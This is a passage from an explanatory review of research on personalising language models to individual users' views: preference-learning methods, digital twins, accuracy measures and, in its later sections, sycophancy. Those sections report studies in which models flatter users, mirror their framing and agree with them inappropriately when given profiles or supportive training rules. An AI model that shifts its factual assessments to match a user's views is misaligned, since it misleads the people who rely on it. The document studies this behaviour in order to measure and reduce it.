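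To prevent this, Kim and Kim create an opposite for every user by reversing all of that user's choices. They train the encoder to put the two at mirror-image positions, so if Dana is at 0.8 on some dimension, her opposite should be at −0.8. An encoder that returns the same *z* for everyone can't separate them this way. They also reduce the influence of *z* when a user's choices give a weak signal. The changes raised accuracy by about five points with four types of user, but by only one point with two types.

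The two sets of results are hard to compare. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which puts a pooled score at a severe disadvantage. Pooled scores were much higher in the replication, perhaps because of a different mix of questions or stronger models. Either way, I would not use the 25-point gain to predict how the method would perform with real people.

### A few weights for each user

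The most direct way to personalise a model is to train a separate copy for each person. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) tried this on people's survey answers but stopped after one of 15 topics, because training for about a thousand individuals was impractical. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users would need something much smaller than a separate copy for each user.

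One option is to train a few scoring functions that everybody shares and store only how much each of them matters to a given user. The score of an answer for user *u* is then a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

Each φₖ is a shared scoring function and each *w* is one of the user's weights. Suppose the first of two functions scores attention to current tenants and the second scores attention to new building. Answer A gets 0.9 and 0.2, and answer B gets 0.3 and 0.8. If Dana's weights are 1.0 and 0.2, A scores 0.94 for her and B scores 0.46. Her landlord's weights are 0.2 and 1.0, so A scores 0.38 for him and B scores 0.86. In practice, training produces functions without names, and none of them is guaranteed to match anything a person would recognise as a value.

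*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares three methods of this kind, PAL, PReF and LoRe. All three train the shared part on a population of users, then fit a new user's weights to that user's choices. Fitting the weights takes little computation and doesn't change the language model. Variational preference learning did better than all three. But the task was to explain product recommendations, and the researchers scored explanations by how much their wording overlapped with a reference text, so the results are a poor guide to whether the same weights could represent a user's politics.

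### Training a model to read a user's choices

Singh and colleagues' method, few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), puts several of a person's past choices in the prompt instead of making a separate estimate of the user. Each past choice includes the question, the two answers and which one the person preferred. The prompt ends with a new question, and training raises the probability of the answer to it that this person preferred and lowers the probability of the other one.

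This resembles the prompting with past answers that Hwang and colleagues tested, but here the model is trained on many users, so it can learn to predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. It can then adapt to a new user by reading that person's choices, without retraining. Eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the person based on the choices, then answers using that description. A user could read this description, like the written value profiles in Sorensen and colleagues' study.

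The method needs many people's choices between answers. Singh and colleagues could not find a suitable public collection, so they generated more than a million choices with language models. For the largest set, they created 1,500 imaginary people and had GPT-4o choose between answers as each person would. A short description of a person often didn't make clear which answer they would choose. In those cases, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the description that would explain the choice. These additions reduced the randomness of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69.

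The repeat survey in Park and colleagues' study showed that real people do not always answer consistently. A model trained on imaginary people who are always consistent may therefore infer too much from a real person's eight choices.

GPT-4o also judged the results, using a description of the imaginary person to compare each method's answers with those of an untrained model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Share of comparisons won (%) |
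|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 67.3 |
| Ordinary preference training (IPO), no personalisation | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3 |
| Untrained model given the person's true description | 90.9 |

The third row, a model that knew nothing about the person, matters most for judging the others. It won 72.4 per cent of the time because preference training had made its answers better in general. FSPO's win rate was 32.6 points above 50 per cent, and about two-thirds of that gain was possible without personalisation. Variational preference learning did worse than the unpersonalised model.

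Singh and colleagues then tested FSPO on 50 real people, who each made nine choices and then compared answers to 11 further questions. FSPO won 68 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model and 72 per cent of those with a model that had learned to imitate the answers in the training data. The researchers kept length, formatting and the number of viewpoints similar, so these don't explain its wins. But they didn't compare FSPO with the model in the third row, so we can't tell how much of the 68 per cent came from fitting answers to the person and how much from giving better answers to everyone.

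These tests concerned films, holidays, podcasts and weekend plans. Singh and colleagues left out personalisation by values because they worried that it could reinforce users' biases. They say they did nothing to reduce that risk. Studies of prompts give some support to this worry. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that profiles and memories made the 13 models it tested more likely to agree with users excessively.

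### Learning from survey answers

Zhao and colleagues tested group preference optimisation on opinions. The method leaves the language model unchanged and uses it only to turn each question and possible answer into an embedding. A separate, smaller network uses some of a group's answers to predict the rest. A "group" can be a country, a demographic category or one person.

During training, the network repeatedly receives a group *g* with *n* known answers, sees *m* of them and has to predict the others. It learns to maximise

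$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m}\big)\right]$$

where each *x* is the embedding of a question with one possible answer, and each *y* is how strongly the group favours that answer. The number of visible answers changes from round to round, so the network gets used to working with few. After training, it can take 15 or 20 examples from a group it has never seen and predict that group's other answers.

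The method beat the best alternative by an average of 7.1 per cent across American groups on OpinionQA, and by 8.4 per cent on a similar collection covering 14 countries. The best alternative was usually to fine-tune the language model itself to learn from examples, which took 4.7 times as long. The models did worse with the examples simply added to the prompt than with no information about the group. Hwang and colleagues had found that including past answers in a prompt helps, but their model was far larger than these, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen little text in that format.

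To test the network on individuals, Zhao and colleagues took 100 people from each of OpinionQA's 15 polls and 30 of each person's answers. They trained the network on 40 per cent of the people, then gave it 12 answers from each remaining person and had it predict the other 18. It was more accurate than the other methods on all 15 topics. This is the closest that research on training has come to testing opinion alignment for real individuals, but all the answers were multiple choice. The network could in principle act as a reward model and steer what an assistant writes, but Zhao and colleagues measured only its predictions.

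Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, also train on surveys, but they fine-tune the language model and aim only at groups. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records of how a particular group answered a particular question. The model reads a description such as "lives in the South" and a question, and training brings its probabilities towards the group's real split by minimising

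$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_H(\cdot \mid q, g) \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, g)\big)\Big]$$

where *p*_H is the split among the people surveyed and *p*_θ is the model's. This differs sharply from the goal of preference training. If renters divide 60–40, a model that also answers 60–40 has a loss of zero, and one that answers 98–2 has a loss of about 0.9. Survey fine-tuning therefore keeps the disagreement that a pooled reward score would remove.

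Suh and colleagues tested four models on OpinionQA questions that were not in the training data, and measured the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one. For Llama 3 70B, the distance fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. Spreading answers evenly across the options gives a distance of 0.178, while two samples of the same people differ by about 0.031. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 46 per cent, but the figures in the results table give reductions of 32 to 40 per cent on these questions.

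The improvement carried over to groups the model had not trained on. For a seven-billion-parameter model, training closed about 47 per cent of the gap between prompting and the best achievable score for the 22 groups in the training data, and about 45 per cent for age groups, which were not in the data. The model also learned to tell groups apart. After training, but not before, its answers for people with similar levels of education were closer together than those for people with very different levels, as they are among real respondents.

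More data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the dataset produced roughly three-quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of their models down to 0.07.

A model trained on SubPOP could estimate that perhaps 60 per cent of people like Dana favour Measure R. That is a reasonable first guess for a user who has just opened an account, but it doesn't show which side she is on. The training data contains only totals for groups defined by one trait at a time, not individuals' answers, and Suh and colleagues leave open whether the model can combine traits, as in a young, conservative renter. Even a model that combined them perfectly would still need something Dana herself has said to predict her view.

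### Choices that belong to someone

All the methods for individuals need a record of who made each choice, which ordinary preference training does not require. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provides this record for 1,500 people, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and how they would like a model to behave, then rated models' answers. An anonymous code links each rating to the participant's profile. The prompts lean towards values and controversy, where people are most likely to disagree, and participants received no instructions about what counts as a good answer.

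PRISM has its own drawbacks as training data. Singh and colleagues say that some of its prompts are poor, such as one participant's claim that the moon landing was faked, and that the survey reveals too little about people to judge whether a newly written answer suits them. Ratings are also ambiguous evidence of opinion, because someone may prefer an answer about abortion because they agree with it, or because it is shorter, kinder or better organised. For example, the personalised reward model introduced in *P-GenRM* (2026) scores answers on qualities including structure, depth, nuance and openness, which are not positions on an issue.

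The same paper shows that PRISM ratings are hard to predict. An untrained Llama model with eight billion parameters picked the answer that a participant preferred 52.0 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and 53.0 per cent when given the participant's demographics. After training, a pooled reward model of that size reached 63.3 per cent, and one with 70 billion parameters reached 63.4 per cent. So a good deal of what people like in an answer is common to all of them. Personalisation can only help predict the rest, and some of that is inconsistency in people's ratings.

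Singh and colleagues report a far better result on PRISM, where FSPO predicted the choices of people it had not trained on 82.8 per cent of the time, against 61.7 per cent for unpersonalised training. If that holds up, it is the strongest evidence that a model can learn from a handful of choices what someone wants to hear on controversial subjects. However, they give the result in one paragraph of an appendix, without a breakdown by subject, and it is a little higher than the rate at which Park and colleagues' participants matched their own earlier answers. The tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but I would like someone else to reproduce the number.

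Other results from 2026 are more modest. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested existing reward models and general-purpose models on choices that depend on the user. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76 per cent in each of the three subject areas. Larger models were not reliably better. In one family of reward models, the version with seven billion parameters beat the one with 20 billion in all three areas.

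### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs from a user | Cost | Serving a new user | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | 2 to 8 choices | 13 to 24 GPU-hours of training for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | Estimates *z* from the choices | Simulated users with fixed priorities, such as honesty |
| Per-user weights | A set of choices | Shared training, then a small calculation per user | Has to fit the weights first | Explanations of recommendations |
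| FSPO | 4 to 9 choices | About 64 GPU-hours for a model of 3 billion parameters | Reads the choices in the prompt | Reviews, explanations and everyday advice, plus PRISM ratings |
| Group preference optimisation | 12 survey answers | A small extra network | Reads the answers | Survey opinions of groups and individuals |
| Survey fine-tuning | A group label | One shared round of fine-tuning | Works from the label | Survey opinions of groups |

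These methods differ little in cost. A few dozen GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the specialised chips that run language models) are a trivial expense for a large company. The methods also require little from the user. Dana could answer a dozen questions in a few minutes, or an assistant could perhaps gather the same information by occasionally offering her two answers and recording which she prefers.

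The last column shows the main difficulty. The methods tested on written answers mostly learned tastes and priorities, while those tested on opinions only chose from fixed answers. Group preference optimisation is the natural choice for predicting Dana's vote on Measure R from the survey answers in her profile, since it has done almost the same thing for real people. FSPO is closer to what she needs for her letter to the newspaper, but its human test covered everyday recommendations. None of these studies had real people read a political argument written on their behalf and judge whether it expressed what they think.

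## Measuring whether a model has a person's opinions right

Researchers measure how well a model predicts people's opinions in several ways, and a model can score perfectly on one measure and fail completely on another. The right measure depends on the task. A campaign that wants to know how a city's renters will vote needs accurate totals, while a personal assistant needs accurate predictions of its own user's opinions.

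### What each measure misses

Exact match counts a near miss as just as wrong as the opposite answer. Collapsed match merges neighbouring options, so a near miss can count as correct, but it can't show whether the model predicted how strongly someone feels. The OpinionQA score doesn't take into account who gave which answer. Correlation across people, which ranges from −1 to 1, is high when the people predicted to be the strongest supporters really are.

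Suppose four renters rate Measure R from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly favour), and three models predict their ratings. All the numbers are invented.

| | Dana | Omar | Mei | Tom | Exact match | Collapsed match | OpinionQA score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
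| Model C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Model A puts every renter on the wrong side, yet it matches the group's distribution perfectly because each rating still appears exactly once. Like Model A, Model B matches the distribution perfectly and gets no individual rating exactly right, but it puts every renter on the correct side. Model C is the most accurate of the three for individuals, but it matches the group's distribution worst because it predicts that nobody feels strongly.

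Correlation has a weakness too, because it doesn't change when every prediction is off by the same amount. If Model C's prediction for each renter were one point lower, its correlation would still be 0.89, but the model would predict that all four oppose the measure.

When a model writes a letter to a newspaper for a user, the letter can't be scored against a fixed set of answers, so the only direct test is to ask the user whether it expresses their view. The user can also judge things that survey questions don't cover, such as whether the letter gives their real reasons. But users may rate a letter highly because it is well written or flattering, so the question should be narrower than "Which answer do you prefer?" Ideally, the user would also compare the letter with an equally polished one written for somebody else.

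### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

People don't always give the same answer twice. They change their minds, misread questions or choose almost at random when they have no firm view. It would be unfair to expect a model to predict Dana's answers perfectly if Dana herself can't reproduce them two weeks later, which is the reason for normalised accuracy. Suppose a model predicts 54 per cent of people's answers exactly, as Hwang and colleagues' best prompt did, and suppose those people repeat 80 per cent of their own answers. Then

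$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{model's accuracy}}{\text{self-repetition rate}} = \frac{0.54}{0.80} = 67.5\%$$

This sounds as if the model has got two-thirds of the way to knowing the person. But Hwang and colleagues' model scored 43 per cent with no information about anyone, which comes to about 54 per cent after the same division. The ratio flatters a model because it gives credit for everything above zero, including what a guess would achieve. A more informative figure is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

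$$\frac{\text{model's accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{self-repetition rate} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0.54 - 0.43}{0.80 - 0.43} \approx 30\%$$

The meaning of an accuracy score depends on the baselines it is compared with. Always giving the most common answer shows what simple counting can do without a language model. Running the same model with an empty profile shows how much of the score comes from general knowledge. Comparison with a profile containing only demographics shows whether the other personal details add anything to a stereotype. If a study reports normalised accuracy without at least the most-common-answer and demographics-only baselines, readers cannot tell whether the model has learned about individuals.

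The self-repetition rate isn't a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy. Suppose Dana wavers on a yes-or-no question and says yes on 80 per cent of occasions. Two of her answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always says yes will be right 80 per cent of the time. Dividing 80 by 68 gives the model a normalised accuracy of 118 per cent. A score near 100 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model has reproduced a person's uncertainty as well as their usual answers.

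### Digital twins

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model set up to answer as a particular real person. Park and colleagues built such agents from interviews, but their data are not public. To provide public data, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 American adults in four rounds, which together took each person almost two and a half hours. The 500 questions covered personality, reasoning, economic choices and demographics, and included classic experiments on errors of judgement. The fourth round repeated the experiments and a set of shopping decisions to measure how consistently people answered.

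The researchers had a model predict each person's responses to those experiments and shopping decisions from the person's other answers. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit. It is 1 minus the error divided by the scale's range, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

In the main analysis, the twins scored 71.7 per cent and people repeating their own answers scored 81.7 per cent, for a reported ratio of about 88 per cent. Random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, which gives a ratio of 72 per cent. The twins' improvement over random guessing, the easiest baseline to beat, was 56 per cent of the improvement people achieved by repeating their own answers.

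Some of the twins' errors were consistently in one direction. About 45 per cent of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that was dangerous but less deadly than the flu it prevented, compared with 4 per cent of the twins. On a political question, about 45 per cent of participants supported increased deportations, while 74 per cent of the twins opposed them.

Several of the same researchers then ran a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share news stories. Each digital twin received its participant's earlier answers to more than 500 questions and then took the same studies.

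| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model that knew nothing about the person achieved about 88 per cent of the twins' advantage over random answers. The difference in accuracy between using the full profile and using 14 demographic facts was within the margin of error. The full profile did improve the correlation, but at 0.197 it was still weak, and the twins' answers accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Correlations were even lower on political outcomes.

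Peng and colleagues give an example of how a profile can improve correlation without improving accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins based on full profiles might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. Similarly, Dana's assistant could correctly predict that she is more favourable to rent control than her neighbour but still be wrong about whether she supports it.

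The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin with a full profile gave answers closer to those of a model with no profile (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the person it was meant to represent (0.252 away).

Some of this compression is sensible, because someone who knows little about a person should guess near the average. If predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, their squared error is smallest when they are scaled to have a standard deviation one fifth that of the answers. Model C in the table of renters did well on individuals partly because its predictions stayed close to the average. But compression is a serious fault when researchers treat a thousand twins as a sample of the public, because most of the people with strong opinions will be missing.

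The profiles also seem to limit accuracy. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on other participants' real answers to each new question. Even with full profiles and 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the profiles apparently held too little information about these outcomes for any method to do much better. The twins' correlation was about the same as the statistical model's when it was trained on about 180 people, which makes the twins useful when nobody has answered the new question yet.

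### Do newer twins do better?

Later tests mostly agree with these results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the Twin-2K-500 experiments with six models and got accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

Peng and colleagues also measured correlation across one person's answers to different questions, and these figures were medium to large. Most people would probably agree more strongly that landlords should repair broken boilers than that cities should ban new hotels. A model that has learned only this general pattern will give answers that correlate well with almost anyone's, even though it can't tell how one person's opinions differ from another's. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher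 correlation in Park and colleagues' interview study was of this second kind.

Zhang and Ma found that the relevance of information mattered more than its amount. When they predicted personality scores, the questions most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the whole profile. This suggests that a dozen answers about housing may predict Dana's vote on Measure R better than hundreds of answers about other subjects.

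*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that low average error can also be misleading for personality, because models often make similar predictions for everyone. In that study, GPT-4 came closest to making predictions specific to each person, but only for some traits.

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested very recent models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work. The models were given profiles of 100 of the employees, with facts such as age, education and job. Fourteen of the models were of a new type that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing an answer. The probabilities from all fourteen were worse forecasts of each person's answers than the percentages of other employees who chose each option.

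Better models may not help much with profiles like these. A statistical regression trained on the real answers of the other 163 employees improved on those percentages by only 1.0 per cent, so the profiles contained almost no information about individual answers. Party membership would predict a vote much better than these profiles predicted attitudes to work. Still, any developer who claims to predict individual users' opinions could easily run the same comparison.

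### More variety doesn't mean more accuracy

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested whether simulated people sound less alike when they are described in more detail. The study used seven models and 100 open-ended questions from real users, on subjects such as religion and economic systems. It compared five levels of description: no description, an occupation, basic demographics, a fuller profile of about 60 words, and a profile with a life story of about 150 words. Yao then used a language model to split the answers into separate opinions, and embeddings to measure how much those opinions differed in meaning.

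One sentence giving an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in variety on most of the models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't reliably help, and it reduced variety on three models. Adding a life story produced a small further gain. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives made little difference, as did raising the temperature, which makes its word choices more random. The occupation sentence did two and a half times as well as the better of these two methods.

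Yao had simulated people answer once, answer follow-up questions, or talk in groups of five. The three formats produced largely different opinions, so combining them yielded a wider range than perfecting any one of them.

However, this experiment measured only the range of opinions, not whether real teachers or nurses hold them. Yao considers a wide range necessary but not sufficient for a faithful simulation. A model could produce a wide range of views that hardly anybody holds. Similarly, Model A in the table had exactly the right variety of opinions but assigned every one to the wrong renter.

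### Multiple choice and open text

Most of these accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, but few people ask an assistant questions in that form. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the answer format changes the opinions that models state by default. It used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral choice.

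When the prompt listed the options but didn't insist on a choice, the four GPT models tested gave only one valid answer in total. Across all ten models tested, most of the invalid replies included a statement that an AI has no personal opinions, and many presented arguments for both sides. Researchers who force a choice are therefore measuring behaviour that a user might never see.

Röttger and colleagues compared forced choices with short pieces of writing, such as a blog post that had to take a clear side, using ten wordings of each request. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in writing. A small Mistral model did the same for 23. Slight rewording also changed answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

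Every change between formats went from agreement to disagreement. That looks more like a tendency to agree with statements in one format or to argue against them in the other than a shift in political outlook. Both models are old now, and Röttger and colleagues thought that later models might be steadier. But their recommendation to test models in the use that matters, try several wordings and limit the conclusion to that setting still applies.

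The format also affects predictions about real people. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a survey answer from a model, using ten open models and 32 million simulated answers. Most of the questions asked how a particular American or German had voted. The study scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a model identifies the supporters of each option. A model that always names the most popular party scores poorly.

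Reading the probability of the model's first word, as Santurkar and colleagues did for OpinionQA, was among the weakest methods. On the 2025 German election, restricting the model's output to valid options raised the score by 0.22, and letting it write freely and then classifying the text raised it by 0.18. On seven of the Pew questions in OpinionQA, no method raised the score by more than about 0.05. Having the model reason first didn't consistently help.

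The first-word method was also unstable. When Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options or replaced their names with letters, the largest models' answers agreed at only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models could output only valid options, agreement was 0.74. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect how the researchers collected the answer rather than a lack of information about the person.

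Ahnert and colleagues turned the free text back into survey options before scoring it, so a letter that supported Measure R for reasons Dana rejects would still count as correct.

### When people change their minds

A prediction can also go out of date. Dana may read something persuasive about rent caps after filling in her profile, and a model that represents her well should be able to predict how she would respond. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta et al., 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of prediction, using data from 391 people in Britain. Each person rated a statement about universal basic income on a five-point scale, read three comments from a Reddit debating forum and rated the statement again. They did the same for penalty shoot-outs in football and for weight-loss drugs, which gave 1,173 before-and-after pairs.

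Six models then simulated each participant. They received the same comments and the person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores. For five of the six, the average final opinion did not differ significantly from the real one.

That result is weak evidence of accuracy for individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference, about 0.01 points, yet it missed each person's final opinion by 0.82 points on average, the second-worst result. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate and still missed by 0.64 points. The main results also lack an important baseline, the prediction that nobody changes their mind. That baseline might be hard to beat, since many participants kept their original opinion.

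When simulating how people change their minds, the models changed opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Most of them also produced too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. The correlation between the models' rankings of how convincing a person would find each comment and the participants' own rankings was close to zero. Each model tended to favour the same comments whoever it was simulating, even though people disagreed about which ones were persuasive.

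The models needed to be given each person's real starting opinion. When they had to guess it from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the distribution wrong, and their final opinions differed significantly from the real ones. In tests on three of the models, removing demographics and personality from the profile made no consistent difference as long as the profile included the real starting opinion.

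Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up in simulations with many rounds of discussion, because each round starts from opinions the model produced in the previous one. An assistant with a long memory could have a similar problem if it updated its record of Dana's views by inference. If she supported Measure R in the spring and has followed the campaign since, the assistant should ask her view again before drafting a letter in the autumn.

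## Adapting to a user and agreeing with a user

Even if an assistant's record of Dana's views is accurate and up to date, its developer still has to decide which responses those views should affect. The assistant is adapting to Dana if it uses her views to write a letter in her name, but it is being sycophantic if, because she hopes so, it tells her that Measure R will make flats easier to find.

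### Two forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model is excessive mirroring of the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery, as when an assistant assures Dana, a tenant, that a quarrel with her landlord is entirely his fault. Perspective sycophancy is excessive framing of an answer from the user's own viewpoint, with or without open agreement. For example, an assistant might summarise a report on rent caps for Dana only in terms of whether they are good or bad for current tenants. This shows her only the concerns she already had, even if the assistant never tells her she is right.

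Both definitions depend on the word "excessive", and Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring a perspective becomes excessive is a normative question. An experiment can measure how far an answer moved towards the user, but someone still has to judge whether it moved too far.

Many tests avoid that judgement by using questions with right answers. A researcher asks a factual question, replies "Are you sure?" and counts how often the model abandons a correct answer. Political questions often have no answer key, so *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, separates agreement with false factual claims from agreement with exaggerated value claims. It also tests whether an assistant will confirm a past conversation that isn't in its memory.

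*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) treats personalisation as one dimension of sycophancy, because praise tailored to someone's circumstances means more to them than generic praise.

### Changing the wording and changing the judgement

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) distinguish two things a profile can affect. Affective alignment covers tone, empathy and rapport, while epistemic alignment covers whether the model adopts the user's beliefs and gives up its own position under pressure. They argue that personalisation should ideally change only affective alignment. An assistant could explain vacancy rates to Dana in plain words and acknowledge her fear of eviction, then give her landlord a brisker explanation with more accounting, as long as both got the same forecast.

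One objection to separating adaptation from agreement is that people may not hear the difference, as Kelley and Riedl concede. A sympathetic answer hedged with "perhaps" can come across as agreement even if a careful reader would find none in it.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test of sycophancy in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The user must have expressed or implied a belief, preference or self-image, the response must shift towards it, and the shift must damage the quality of the reasoning, for example by dropping a needed correction, overstating certainty or leaving out relevant alternatives. A response can meet all three conditions without containing a factual error.

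They illustrate this with a user who says an adviser is overreacting and a paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. One response praises the introduction's strengths and suggests checking a few things before submission. The other agrees the adviser is too cautious and advises against spending much time on revision. Both are friendly, but only the second is sycophantic, because it replaces real uncertainty with unsupported confidence.

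In a pilot with 48 examples, three people applied these conditions, and their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least (0.46) on whether the user had expressed or implied anything for the model to agree with. The test seems usable, but 48 examples are too few to show much more.

A simple way to apply either proposal is to imagine Dana's landlord, whose profile contains the opposite views, asking the same question. The two answers can differ in tone, length and vocabulary. If they differ on how many flats will be available next year, a profile has changed the substance of at least one of them.

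### Where the line is hard to draw

An assistant can safely tailor an example to the user if the example only explains an idea, but not if it supports a conclusion. If Dana asks how a 3 per cent rent cap works, the assistant can use her own rent, and it can show her landlord the same calculation from a landlord's point of view. But suppose they each ask what rent caps do to a city, and the assistant tells Dana about a family who kept their home and her landlord about an owner who couldn't afford a new roof. Both stories may be true, but each serves as evidence about the policy's effects, and the assistant has chosen that evidence based on the user's profile.

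The order of arguments is a harder case. Two answers can contain the same six arguments, with Dana's side first in hers and the landlord's side first in his. Both arguably pass Li and colleagues' test because neither leaves anything out, but a user who reads only the opening paragraph will see only the half of the case they already believed. This hardly matters in a short answer, but in a long one it is safer to base the order on the question, so that someone who asks about eviction reads about eviction first whatever their politics.

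Some questions have no correct answer that a model would abandon by adapting to the user. Whether a rent cap is fair, for example, depends on how much weight someone gives to security and to property rights. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) puts claims grounded in faith, values or moral frameworks in a separate category, so that its measure of sycophancy doesn't have to label them true or false. An assistant can reasonably help Dana, a tenant, work out what follows from her own priorities, but it shouldn't present the result as its independent verdict. If it tells Dana "you're right, the cap is fair" and tells her landlord "you're right, the cap is unfair", neither has received an assessment. It can also misstate the facts on which a value judgement rests, or wrongly imply that nobody reasonable disagrees.

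A user may also ask for one side only, such as the strongest case for Measure R. As with Dana's letter to the newspaper, the answer needn't give landlords equal space. By the landlord test, a landlord who makes the same request, perhaps to prepare for a debate, should get much the same case. The problem arises when Dana asks a neutral question and gets only her own side's arguments because the assistant has guessed from her profile, rather than learned from her request, that she wants them. Even when she asks for one side, the assistant needn't end by telling her that the measure will work.

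### How supportive training can reward agreement

Developers trying to adapt a model to its users could unintentionally make it sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rules for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and social harmony. They chose qualities that a model judge seemed likely to treat as agreement with the user. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

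The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of rules and on a matching set that rewarded the opposite quality. Models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The gap is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. Twenty randomly chosen qualities produced gaps in both directions, so the result shows that a badly written rule can have this effect, but it doesn't show that most rules do.

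Human preferences favored agreeable answers less than people often assume. In three datasets of choices between two answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right. A reward model trained on such choices might still learn to give agreement a high score in general.

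### Personas in advice and debate

Kelley and Riedl tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on five datasets. They created 500 personas by randomly drawing traits such as age, income, education, agreeableness and intelligence, then having GPT-4o turn each set into a short first-person description. The personas did not specify opinions on the questions. Each model answered every question with and without a random persona. The models received no instructions about how to use the personas.

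A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then compared the two answers and had to pick one. If the persona made no difference, the personalised answer would win 50 per cent of the time.

| Task and quality compared | Personalised answer rated higher (%) | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: emotional validation | 65.8 | 6 up |
| Advice: suggestive, less directive wording | 70.0 | 8 up |
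| Advice: acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8 | 8 down |
| Moral judgement: emotional validation | 63.8 | 7 up |
| Moral judgement: suggestive, less directive wording | 68.3 | 7 up |
| Moral judgement: acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9 | 3 up |
| Moral judgement: blame placed on the user | 50.3 | None |
| Debate: openness when the user disagrees | 72.6 | 8 up |
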